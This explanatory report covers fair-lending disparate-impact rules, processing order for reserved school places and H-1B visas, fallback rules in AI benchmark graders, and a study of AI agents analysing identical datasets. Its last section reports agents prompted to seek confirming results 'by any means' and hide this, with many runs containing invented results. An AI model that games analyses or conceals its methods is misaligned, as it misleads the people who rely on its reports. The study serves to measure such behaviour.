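The regulation still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for race or sex. A lender that picks Model 1 in order to refuse more women therefore breaks the rule, but one that picks it without checking its effect on women does not, even though Bea is denied her loan in both cases.

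The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first lawsuit on May 27 in a federal court in Washington, D.C. According to their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the CFPB considers its position the best reading of the act's text and therefore sees no need to weigh the act's purpose. The plaintiffs reply that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, the phrase the Supreme Court used when it recognised disparate impact in employment. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

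The two sides also disagree about whether searching for a fairer model is itself discriminatory. According to the complaint, the CFPB holds that reducing disparate-impact risk encourages or requires lenders to treat people differently because of their group. The plaintiffs answer that their analyses don't encourage lenders to treat similar applicants differently. In the ten-person example, both have a point. Model 2 could apply the same formula to everyone without using anyone's sex as an input, but a lender that chose it to equalise approval rates would have considered sex in making that choice, and Finn would lose his loan as a result.

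Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analyses that help lenders find less discriminatory models. They say clients cut their spending after the rule appeared, and other companies paused negotiations with SolasAI. Both firms have money at stake and need to show harm to sue. Still, lenders' spending on such services is fairly direct evidence of how much they search for less discriminatory models.

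The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). News coverage up to early December 2026 showed no ruling in either case.

### Who still has a reason to look?

Mortgage lenders have the clearest reason, because the Fair Housing Act also covers housing loans. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic UDAP* that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and they think changing this would probably require Congress to act. The act doesn't help someone refused a credit card or an ordinary car loan.

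Other lenders could still face private lawsuits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule changes the CFPB's position but doesn't settle what the act means, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model*. They add that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question. A lender that stops checking its models could therefore be held liable if judges disagree with the CFPB.

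That bet may look attractive, because supervision gave lenders more reason to check than private lawsuits did. *The Fair Lending Model*, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, found that the main driver of this work was supervision, in which government examiners inspect a lender's practices without waiting for a complaint. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team, but lenders varied widely in how they searched for less discriminatory models. Some interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent firms that take the work seriously. If the finding about supervision is right, many lenders will search less once federal examiners stop asking about disparate impact, even if rejected applicants can still sue.

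State law gives some lenders another reason to search for fairer models. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument resembles the CFPB's objection to searching for fairer models.

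Every state also has a consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive practices. Gillis and colleagues explain that under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. State laws vary, but a similar test might help Bea, because she could not have avoided the refusal and Model 1 brings the lender no extra profit. The lender could answer that Model 2 would injure Finn just as much, and courts have given little guidance on how to weigh such harms. Seven states exempt most lenders from these laws.

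Rules on accuracy, rather than discrimination, may give lenders in Europe a reason to compare equally accurate models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that companies could use information about disagreement between models to help meet the accuracy provisions of the EU's AI Act. That information would show that Bea's and Finn's outcomes depend on the choice of model, and a human could review their applications before the lender refused either of them.

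## Tie-breaking and processing order in school places and work visas

School systems and visa offices often have more applicants with equal claims than places, and they usually break the ties with a lottery. If they also reserve some places for one group, they have to decide whether to fill the reserved places or the open ones first. In Boston, that decision undid most of a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of school choice. In the US visa system, similar decisions can shift thousands of work visas a year.

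### Eight children and four places

Suppose a school has four places and reserves two for children who live nearby. Eight children apply, and each has a lottery number, with 1 the best. Open places go to the remaining children with the best numbers, and reserved places go to the remaining nearby children with the best numbers.

| Lottery number | Home | Nothing reserved | Reserved places filled first | Reserved places filled last |
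|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | open place | reserved place | open place |
| 2 | far | open place | open place | open place |
| 3 | near | open place | reserved place | reserved place |
| 4 | far | open place | open place | none |
| 5 | near | none | none | reserved place |
| 6 | far | none | none | none |
| 7 | near | none | none | none |
| 8 | far | none | none | none |

If the school fills the reserved places first, they go to children 1 and 3, who would have got in anyway. Children 2 and 4 then take the open places because they have better numbers than the remaining nearby children, so the school admits the same four children as it would with no reserve. If it fills the reserved places last, children 1 and 2 take the open places and the reserved places go to children 3 and 5, so child 5 gets in instead of child 4.

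Both procedures reserve two places for nearby children. Filling the reserved places first guarantees these children at least two places, which helps them only if they would otherwise have won fewer. Filling the reserved places last gives them two places in addition to any open ones they win. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a monograph on the design of such systems, calls the first rule "minimum guarantee" and the second "over-and-above". A programmer or AI agent told only to reserve half the places could write either one, and both would pass a test that checked for at least two nearby children.

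### Boston's walk zones

Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to assign school places in 1999. Many residents then wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted to keep letting families choose. The school committee compromised by cutting the share of places with priority for children in a school's walk zone from 100% to 50%. *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) gives the walk zone as one mile. The official policy made half of each school's places "subject to walk zone preference" and opened the rest to children from elsewhere, but it did not specify which half to fill first.

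In 2005 the city adopted a new assignment method called deferred acceptance, which works as follows:

1. Each child applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the strongest claims, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. That school compares the new applicants with those it is holding and again keeps the strongest.
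4. The process stops when no school rejects anyone.

Boston's version treated the two halves of a school as separate schools, so it required a preference between them for each child. Families had none, since a place is the same in either half. According to *Minimalist Market Design*, the system ranked the walk-zone half first for every child. It therefore considered nearby children for the reserved places before the other places, as in the table's fourth column.

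Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, measured the effect by rerunning the city's assignments for 2009 to 2012 under different rules. They could reuse the families' real lists because, under deferred acceptance, a family cannot gain by listing schools out of its true order. These are the results for the 8,333 applicants to the first kindergarten year.

| Rule | Children placed in their walk zone | Share of applicants |
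|---|---|---|
| Nothing reserved | 3,849 | 46.2% |
| Half reserved, filled first | 3,879 | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual rule | 3,930 | 47.2% |
| Half reserved, filled last | 4,570 | 54.8% |
| Everything reserved | 4,787 | 57.4% |

The actual rule differs a little from the second row because children from outside the walk zone who had a sibling at the school tried for the open places first. Over four years, the rule put only 81 more children in nearby schools than a system with no reserve would have. Filling the reserved places last would have put 721 more there. Boston could have matched its actual result by reserving only 5 to 10% of places and filling those last, so the 50-50 compromise was in practice closer to 10-90.

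The priority could have made a real difference, since reserving every place would have changed the outcome for 19% of these applicants, compared with 3% for reserving none. This suggests that the effect wasn't small simply because most families wanted nearby schools anyway.

Changing the processing order mainly affects which children get their first or second choice. It hardly affects how many do, as Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) found in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, an earlier version of the study. A city therefore has little reason to prefer one order on efficiency grounds, and the decision is about whether a popular school should favour children who live nearby.

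A reserve's effect across a whole city is harder to predict than its effect at one school. The 2013 paper gives an example with four schools and eight children in which reserving one more place reduces the number of children at nearby schools from six to five. The extra reserved place displaces a child, who then displaces others elsewhere. In the Boston data, however, larger reserves consistently put more children in nearby schools.

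The sources disagree about when the problem began. The 2018 article suggests that nearby children had little advantage from 1999 onwards, but *Minimalist Market Design* dates the loss of their priority to 2005. The assignment data start in 2009, so they cannot show which date is right. The later date seems more likely, because the assumption about which half children preferred is part of the method that Boston adopted in 2005.

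### How the discovery changed the 2013 reform

In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for a system that would put "priority on children attending schools closer to their homes". A year of debate followed, with more than 70 public meetings. In the autumn the school department proposed five plans that would limit how many schools a family could list, so that fewer children from elsewhere would compete for each school's open places.

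Nobody in the debate knew that the processing order was already working against nearby children. Some supporters of neighbourhood schools suspected a problem, because nearby children were getting only about half the places at popular schools. With half the places reserved for them and a fair chance at the rest, they should have got more, but the supporters couldn't find the cause. Even the researchers were surprised, although two of them, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, had been publishing on Boston's school assignments since 2005.

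Pathak and Sönmez reported the finding to the school department, and the mayor's advisory committee heard a presentation on it. The department immediately recommended a different order, which would fill half of the reserved places, then all the open ones, then the remaining reserved ones. In the rerun data, this order put 50.7% of kindergarten applicants in nearby schools, midway between the results of filling the reserved places first and filling them last.

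Once people understood the processing order, they fought over it. Supporters of neighbourhood schools said the error had shut hundreds of children out and that only a new order would honour the 1999 policy. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council wanted to keep the existing order. It argued that giving nearby children more of an advantage would disproportionately harm Black and Hispanic students, who relied more on good schools outside their own walk zones. Dur and colleagues add that some supporters of choice liked the existing rule because it made them appear to have conceded half the places when they had conceded almost nothing.

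The advisory committee recommended that the city keep the existing order and reconsider it in two years. Superintendent Carol Johnson overruled the committee in March 2013 and proposed abolishing the walk-zone priority, because people believed it helped children attend nearby schools when it did not. The city agreed that month. Its new system also limited each family to a list of schools based on the family's address, which built in some preference for nearby schools. For the ninth grade, where admission was citywide, the 50-50 split and the old order were still in place in April 2013.

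A city councillor, John Connolly, had asked why the priority should be removed if that would change nothing. Johnson's answer was honesty, and the reform was clearly more honest than the old system. But the priority had failed because of the processing order, and the city could have repaired it by changing that order. By abolishing the priority instead, the city settled the 1999 dispute in favour of the side that the error had already been helping, although the shorter lists gave the other side something in return.

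### The same two quotas for work visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialised knowledge. Under a 2004 law, 65,000 of these visas a year are open to all eligible workers, and another 20,000 are reserved for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Congress left the procedure for allocating the visas to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

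USCIS has since used four procedures. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025) show in *Immigration Lottery Design* that all four meet the law's main requirements. They compared the procedures by applying each to the same pool of 55,900 applicants with an American advanced degree and 137,017 without, the average numbers for fiscal years 2013 to 2017.

| Fiscal years | Filled first | Ranking of applicants | Visas for advanced-degree holders |
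|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | general quota | one for both quotas | 38,834 |
| 2006–2008 | reserved quota | one for both quotas | 24,630 |
| 2009–2019 | reserved quota | separate for each quota | 33,495 |
| 2020 | general quota | separate for each quota | 38,834 |

The last two rows are calculated as follows. If USCIS fills the general quota first, advanced-degree holders are 55,900 of the 192,917 applicants for it, so they win 29% of the 65,000 general visas, or 18,834. They then receive the 20,000 reserved visas. If USCIS fills the reserved quota first, 20,000 advanced-degree holders receive those visas and leave the pool. The remaining 35,900 are 21% of the 172,917 people competing for general visas, so they win 13,495 of them, 5,339 fewer than when USCIS fills the general quota first.

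The order used from 2006 to 2008 resembles Boston's. The highest-ranked advanced-degree holders used up the reserved visas, and those lower in the same ranking competed for the general ones. With the numbers in the table, advanced-degree holders would get 29% of all 85,000 visas, the same share as with no reserve.

However, the drop of about 14,000 between the first two rows does not show how many visas were lost in 2006. USCIS ranked applications by date of arrival at the time, and in all three years the reserved visas ran out later than the general ones, so the reserve must have helped some advanced-degree holders who applied after the general visas were gone. The estimates compare the rules fairly, but they use a later and larger pool of applicants.

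### Who chose the visa order?

In the first procedure, the reserved visas came last because the law took effect in March 2005, after USCIS had already allocated that year's 65,000 general visas. For 2006, the agency applied its interpretation that the first 20,000 advanced-degree holders did not count towards the general quota. In 2008, it replaced ranking by arrival time with lotteries, because employers had paid for overnight delivery and more than 150,000 petitions had arrived on one day. It gave advanced-degree holders a separate draw for the reserved visas.

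USCIS did little to publicise these changes and gave logistical reasons for them. Pathak and colleagues think the agency may not have realised how much the changes affected advanced-degree holders. This is an inference from omissions in the official record, but a reasonable one, because the reserve was meant to favour those applicants and the 2006 rule favoured them as little as the law allowed.

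The 2019 change was deliberate. President Trump had ordered reforms to direct H-1B visas to the most skilled or best-paid workers, and USCIS proposed filling the general quota first. It estimated that this would increase the number of advanced-degree holders who get visas by up to 16%, or 5,340 workers. Pathak and colleagues' figure is the same except for rounding. DHS adopted the change in its *Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File H-1B Petitions*.

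Some commenters on the proposal argued that the reversal broke the 2004 law, according to Immigration Impact, a website on immigration policy. USCIS replied that the law was unclear and that the agency's reading was reasonable. Opponents could challenge the new processing order because the agency had announced it and its expected effect in advance. The two earlier changes attracted much less attention, although they moved more visas in Pathak and colleagues' comparison (about 14,200 and 8,900).

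Even people with money at stake find processing order hard to understand. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez offered 1,013 Americans pairs of reserve systems and paid them according to how good a chance of admission their choice gave them. *Immigration Lottery Design* reports that about 40% of these participants chose as if the order made no difference, and almost nobody's choices showed full understanding. A public consultation that describes only the size of a reserve would therefore leave most people unaware of much of what they were being asked to approve.

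### The visa draw in 2026

A rule in force since February 27, 2026 replaced the equal lottery with a weighted one. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker gets one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the offered salary reaches. The rule changes the odds within each draw but not the order of the quotas. It also explicitly puts the general quota first in any year when USCIS suspends online registration.

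DHS wrote the rule to favour "higher-skilled and higher-paid" workers, but it had to make more choices to turn that aim into a procedure. Wage levels are specific to an occupation and a local area, so someone whose salary is high for a modestly paid occupation can get four entries while a better-paid worker in a highly paid occupation gets one. A single national pay scale would favour different people. If several employers register the same worker, DHS uses the lowest of the wage levels, so a second job offer at a lower level can reduce that person's chance of a visa.

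Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) reported that the first weighted draw took place in 2026 and that USCIS had filled the year's quotas by July. According to *美国H-1B新政* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 71.5% of the selected workers had an American master's degree or higher, up from 57% the year before, and only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level.

The weighting probably contributed to the rise, but registrations also fell from 344,000 to 212,000, and the government introduced a $100,000 fee for workers applying from abroad. International students already in the United States did not have to pay the fee, which would also have raised the share of workers with American degrees.

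### One lottery number or several?

Boston gave each child a single random number and used it at every school, for both reserved and open places. In the example with eight children, children 5 and 7 missed out on the reserved places because they had poor numbers, and the same numbers then counted against them for the open places.

A second lottery for the open places would remove part of this disadvantage. Suppose a school has 100 places, reserves half for nearby children and fills those first, and 100 nearby children and 100 others apply. With one lottery, about 50 nearby children get in, because the 50 who missed the reserved places have poor lottery numbers. With a second lottery, those 50 get new numbers but are still outnumbered two to one, so they win about 17 of the 50 open places, and about 67 nearby children get in overall. Filling the reserved places last would admit about 75.

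In the Boston data, using two lottery numbers instead of one placed 155 more kindergarten applicants in nearby schools when the reserved places were filled first. In Pathak and colleagues' comparison, the separate visa lottery introduced for 2009 similarly gave advanced-degree holders about 8,900 more visas.

A city can go further and draw a separate number for each child at every school. One unlucky draw then no longer hurts a child's chances at every school, which sounds fairer, but fewer children may get their first choice. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Kim and Leo both rank them X, Y, Z, and Mia ranks them Y, Z, X.

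Kim and Leo first compete for X. The loser then competes with Mia for Y. Under a single lottery, the loser keeps the number that lost at X, and so beats Mia only one time in three. With a new number, the chance is one in two. If the loser gets Y, Mia gets her second choice, Z. If Mia gets Y, she has her first choice and the loser gets their third.

| Average number of children who get their | One number per child | A number at each school |
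|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Second choice | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Third choice | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A single lottery for all schools gives more children their first choice than separate lotteries at each school, but it also leaves more with their last. Which is better depends on whether a city cares more about satisfying as many families as possible or about protecting the unluckiest. The instruction to "break ties at random" allows either method.

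### Places that children would rather swap

Separate lottery numbers at each school can also leave two children wanting each other's places. Suppose Mia now ranks the schools Y, X, Z, while Kim and Leo keep their lists. The lottery at X puts Mia first, Kim second and Leo third. The lottery at Y puts Leo first, Kim second and Mia third.

Kim beats Leo for X, so Leo applies to Y and displaces Mia. Mia then applies to X and displaces Kim, who loses to Leo at Y and ends up at Z. Mia now has X and Leo has Y. If they swapped, both would have their first choice and Kim would be no worse off.

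Kim could still object, because the swap would give X to Leo, who had a worse number there. Allowing swaps would also give families a reason to apply to a popular school they didn't want, so they could trade the place later. Families could then no longer rely on the advice to list schools in their true order.

When each child has one number and there are no other priorities, such a swap cannot arise, because the process gives the same result as letting children choose in order of their numbers. Children who choose earlier have already passed over the places that later children receive, so they have no reason to trade.

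Dur and colleagues cite work showing that separate lottery numbers can waste opportunities of this kind, including research by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth on New York's high school match. To look for the same loss in Boston, they count the children left without a place after the main round. When the reserved places came first, a second number at each school raised this count in every grade they studied, by 27 and 30 in the two kindergarten years and by 55 in the sixth grade. When the reserved places came last, the count stayed the same in one grade, fell by two in another and rose by 17 in the third. The losses were small among thousands of applicants, and they come from using two numbers within a school, so they are weak evidence of how a separate lottery at every school would perform.

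Boston's school department had a more practical objection, that a second number would be hard to explain to families. This was partly why, in 2013, it recommended the mixed order, which needed only one.

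## Unreadable answers in AI benchmark scoring

Like "break ties at random" for a school system, the instruction "count the correct answers" leaves choices open, though they are less obvious. Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. But language models often reply in sentences, even to multiple-choice questions, so the scoring code has to turn each reply into an A, B, C or D before checking it against the answer key.

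The code that scores a model's replies is called a grader, and it has two parts. The parser searches the reply for the chosen option, for example by looking for a capital letter after the words "the answer is". The fallback determines what happens if the parser finds no option or can't narrow several to one. A programmer or AI agent asked to report a model's accuracy has to write both, or use someone else's.

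### One hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the parser can't read the other 20 replies.

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Pick an option at random | (60 + 20 × ¼) / 100 | 65% on average |
| Drop them | 60 / 80 | 75% |

A second model gives 100 readable replies, 63 of them right, so it scores 63% under every rule. It beats the first model by 3 points if the grader counts unreadable replies as wrong, but loses by 12 if the grader drops them. If the grader picks a random answer for each unreadable reply, the second model usually loses by about 2 points, but wins about one time in eleven by chance.

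Some graders instead replace an unreadable answer with a fixed default, such as "yes" on a yes-or-no test. The score then depends on how many of the affected questions have "yes" as the right answer.

The rules create different incentives. Counting unreadable replies as wrong rewards a model for always naming an option, even when it doesn't know the answer, because 20 blind guesses would earn 5 points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises right-or-wrong grading in influential benchmarks for rewarding guessing and bluffing. Dropping unreadable replies rewards a model for answering only when it is likely to be right, much as clinic D could gain by withholding its survey. Replacing unreadable replies with random picks gives them the same average credit as blind guesses, so a model gains nothing by choosing one over the other, but it adds about five correct answers that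 the model never gave.

A benchmark can also reward caution explicitly. The current index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* weights accuracy on one test at 10% and avoiding false answers on the same test at 5%.

Two recent medical benchmarks treat unreadable answers in opposite ways. *JMed48k* (2026), based on Japanese licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong because such an exam measures correct answers, not the ability to abstain. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable replies from the score, reports them separately and shows the effect of counting them as wrong. The choice can determine which model ranks first. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, Kimi-K3 ranks first if invalid answers count as wrong,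 but Qwen3.8-Max, third under that rule, ranks first if they are dropped.

### Eight graders, one set of replies

These three benchmarks disclose their rules, but many others do not explain theirs. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) audited the graders of eight published benchmarks that ask questions about images. They collected replies from five openly available models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card, and graded the same replies in different ways.

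| Fallback | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Pick the option spelled most like the reply | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA, MathVista |
| Pick an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Assume "yes" | POPE |
| Count the reply as wrong | MathVision |

MMAD contains questions about defects in industrial parts. One model replied "The object is a nail" to a question with the options "Yes" and "No". The grader rated this reply as slightly more similar to "Yes", which was the right answer, and marked it correct.

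On MMAD's 1,670 questions, the fallback changed two models' scores by more than 20 points.

| Model | Unreadable replies | Score if they count as wrong | Score with closest spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% |

The other three models always gave a clear letter, so the fallback did not change their scores. On most of the other benchmarks, it changed scores by 1 to 5 points, and by up to 10 for models that gave rambling answers.

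Human readers who couldn't see the answer key judged what the models had answered in 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies. Only 23% of these replies committed to an option, but the benchmark's closest-spelling rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Counting them all as wrong was much more accurate, though it missed the 17% that gave the right answer in words, such as "No." If the sample is typical, crediting those answers would add about 6 points to the two models' scores on average.

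The closest-spelling rule can also lower a score. PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, applies it to every reply, including those its parser has already read correctly. Llama gained 2 points from unreadable replies but lost 21 because the rule replaced correctly parsed answers, for a net loss of 19 points.

Changing only the fallback did not reliably change the models' order. The strongest model stayed first, except for one change on MMMU that could easily be due to chance. The larger risk is comparing scores from papers that used different graders, or treating a score as a measure of how well a model will work.

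### Errors in the parser

Changing the parser affected the rankings. ScienceQA's parser accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." The models mostly wrote the second form, and the grader replaced those answers with random picks. Accepting both forms, and counting the remaining unreadable replies as wrong, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last place to fourth.

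Hasan and Lwowski also found two cases in which benchmark developers had changed a parser without reporting it. MMAD comes with 13 versions of its scoring script. If a reply contains several option letters, eleven keep the last and two keep the first. This did not affect the scores of the models MMAD's developers originally tested. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons in writing and repeats the options before it answers, scores 78.4% if the script keeps the last letter and 68.9% if it keeps the first. All its replies were readable, so no fallback was involved. In the second case, MMMU's parser searches the whole reply, but the parser for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Neither benchmark's paper mentions the change.

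Hugging Face's correction to its widely used Open LLM Leaderboard had larger effects. According to the company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old grader required models to state their maths answers in a fixed sentence and often marked correct answers wrong if they came in another form. Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with a better parser. Maths scores rose by 4.66 points on average, and the top 20 in maths changed completely. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although its top four stayed the same.

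Strong models now rarely give unreadable replies if they have room to finish. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops such replies, but its grader could read 99.9% of about 102,000. Length limits can still make replies unreadable, especially for models that reason at length before answering. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), length limits left about 95% of two reasoning models' replies unreadable. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model on 1,319 school maths problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With a limit of 512, the score for the same replies ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three parsers was used.

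Sometimes so many replies are unreadable that no fallback gives a useful score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one task, the parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. Dropping the rest gives a score of 100%, and counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When the researchers standardised how answers were requested and parsed, the model scored 70.9%.

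### Ties in knowledge graphs

Researchers had found a similar problem years earlier in the evaluation of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Paris is the capital of France". To test a model that fills in missing links, researchers hide a known fact, have the model score every possible answer, and rank the answers by score. The correct answer earns 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average over all questions is the model's mean reciprocal rank.

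If several answers have the same score, the grader needs a tie-breaking rule. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that the graders behind several impressive results put the correct answer first among the tied ones. Under that rule, a model that gives every answer the same score would get a perfect result. Two of the models tied many wrong answers with the correct one, an average of 125 for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE. The older model ConvE had almost no such ties.

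| Model | Published result | Ties broken at random | Correct answer last among ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

CapsE had appeared to be 61% better than ConvE, but with random tie-breaking it scored less than half as high as ConvE. The score of a third model, KBAT, fell from 0.518 to 0.157 for a different reason, a bug that had leaked test data.

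Putting the correct answer first was an error because it used the answer key to break the tie, and anyone using the model to find an unknown fact would have no answer key. It was less obvious which rule should replace it, for example when the correct answer ties with three wrong ones for first place.

| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Correct answer first | 1.00 |
| Random order | 0.52 on average |
| Middle of the tied places (2.5) | 0.40 |
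| Correct answer last | 0.25 |

Sun and colleagues recommended random order, because someone choosing between equally scored answers would have to pick at random. *MLMLM* (2020) soon adopted this rule, and *GLIDR* (2025) still uses it. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) proposed the middle place instead. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) puts the correct answer last, on the grounds that random order can overestimate performance. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still discusses tie-breaking as an important part of evaluation. These later papers all avoid the flattering rule but don't agree on a replacement.

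Tie-breaking rules can also affect language models' scores. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested a method in which a model rates each option separately from 0 to 100 and the highest rating wins. For two of the four models, the tie-breaking rule alone determined whether the answer was right on about a fifth of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Both models mostly gave ratings in multiples of 5, which made ties common.

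### Measurement error or value choice?

A grader that records "The object is a nail" as "Yes", or finds no answer in "The answer is (B)", makes a measurement error. The remedy is a better parser. MathVista, for example, uses a language model to extract the answer before applying the closest-spelling rule, which cuts the rule's effect from 10 points to 0.9. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that such a check takes about one person-day per benchmark.

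Some replies contain no answer, so even a perfect parser can't extract one. How to score those replies depends on what the score is for. A company that wants a model to process forms unattended should count them as failures, since it can't use them. A researcher comparing what two models know might leave them out and report how many there were.

Counting unreadable answers as wrong is risky in a test of dangerous knowledge, because it can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. In October 2026 the AI company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency using such a test would need to know whether a low score came from wrong answers or unreadable ones.

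Berriche and colleagues likewise say that there is more than one defensible way to treat unreadable answers, and to give partial credit for nearly correct ones. They argue that software can't settle these choices because it can't determine what a benchmark is meant to measure.

The fallback may do little harm in a research table if the same grader scored every model and readers care only about the ranking. It matters much more when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose an agency buys only models that score at least 70%. The model with 60 right answers out of 100 qualifies if the grader drops unreadable replies, but not if it counts them as wrong. If a developer instead withholds any model that scores at least 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge, the same results block the release when unreadable replies are dropped and allow it when they are counted as wrong. In both cases, the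 person who wrote the fallback may have decided the outcome without knowing about the threshold.

Scores do inform such decisions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of AI evaluation reports. Fernandez-Llorca (2025) notes in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks have a growing role in regulation. None of these studies documents a purchase or release that depended on a fallback, but such a case would be hard to spot. In the cybersecurity audit, the documentation left out or contradicted 44 of the 72 settings needed to reproduce the scores.

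Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable replies and the score under at least two rules for handling them. For the model in the example, the evaluator could report that 20% of replies were unreadable and that the model scored 60% with those replies counted as wrong and 75% with them excluded. The agency and the developer could then each apply the rule that suits their decision. This would take little extra work if the evaluator has kept the original replies, because changing the rule doesn't require running the model again.

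## AI agents that analyse the same data differently

Unlike a benchmark grader, which applies the same hidden rule to every reply, an agent that analyses a dataset makes dozens of choices in a row, and two agents with identical instructions can make them differently. Human analysts can differ in the same way. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football dataset and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Teams can reach different results without anyone making a mistake, because an analysis contains many forks, points where more than one option is defensible.

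### Nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 4,946 analyses using four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received one of three questions with a dataset:

- whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players, using the 2018 data;
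- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using a randomised trial;
- whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, using American election surveys.

The researchers specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, so results couldn't differ just because one agent reported a difference and another a ratio. For the football question, the quantity was the adjusted difference between the two groups' chances of a red card. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data and handle missing values, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsound statistics. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

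Even among the valid runs, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many variables the agent controlled for and whether it pooled data from several election years.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents five personas.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
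| Standard | None beyond the basic request for rigour | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the data to support the hypothesis | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Search for the most supportive analysis that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | Do the same by any means, and keep this out of the report | 57% |

Only the last two personas were told to seek confirmation. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed greatly between the sceptical negative persona and the strong confirmation-seeking one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The difference between the negative and positive personas, which varied only in their expectations, was modest.

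The auditor rejected more than half the runs from the two confirmation-seeking personas, which narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models being judged. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet's runs may have been better, or Sonnet may have applied the same standard of what is reasonable as both analyst and auditor.

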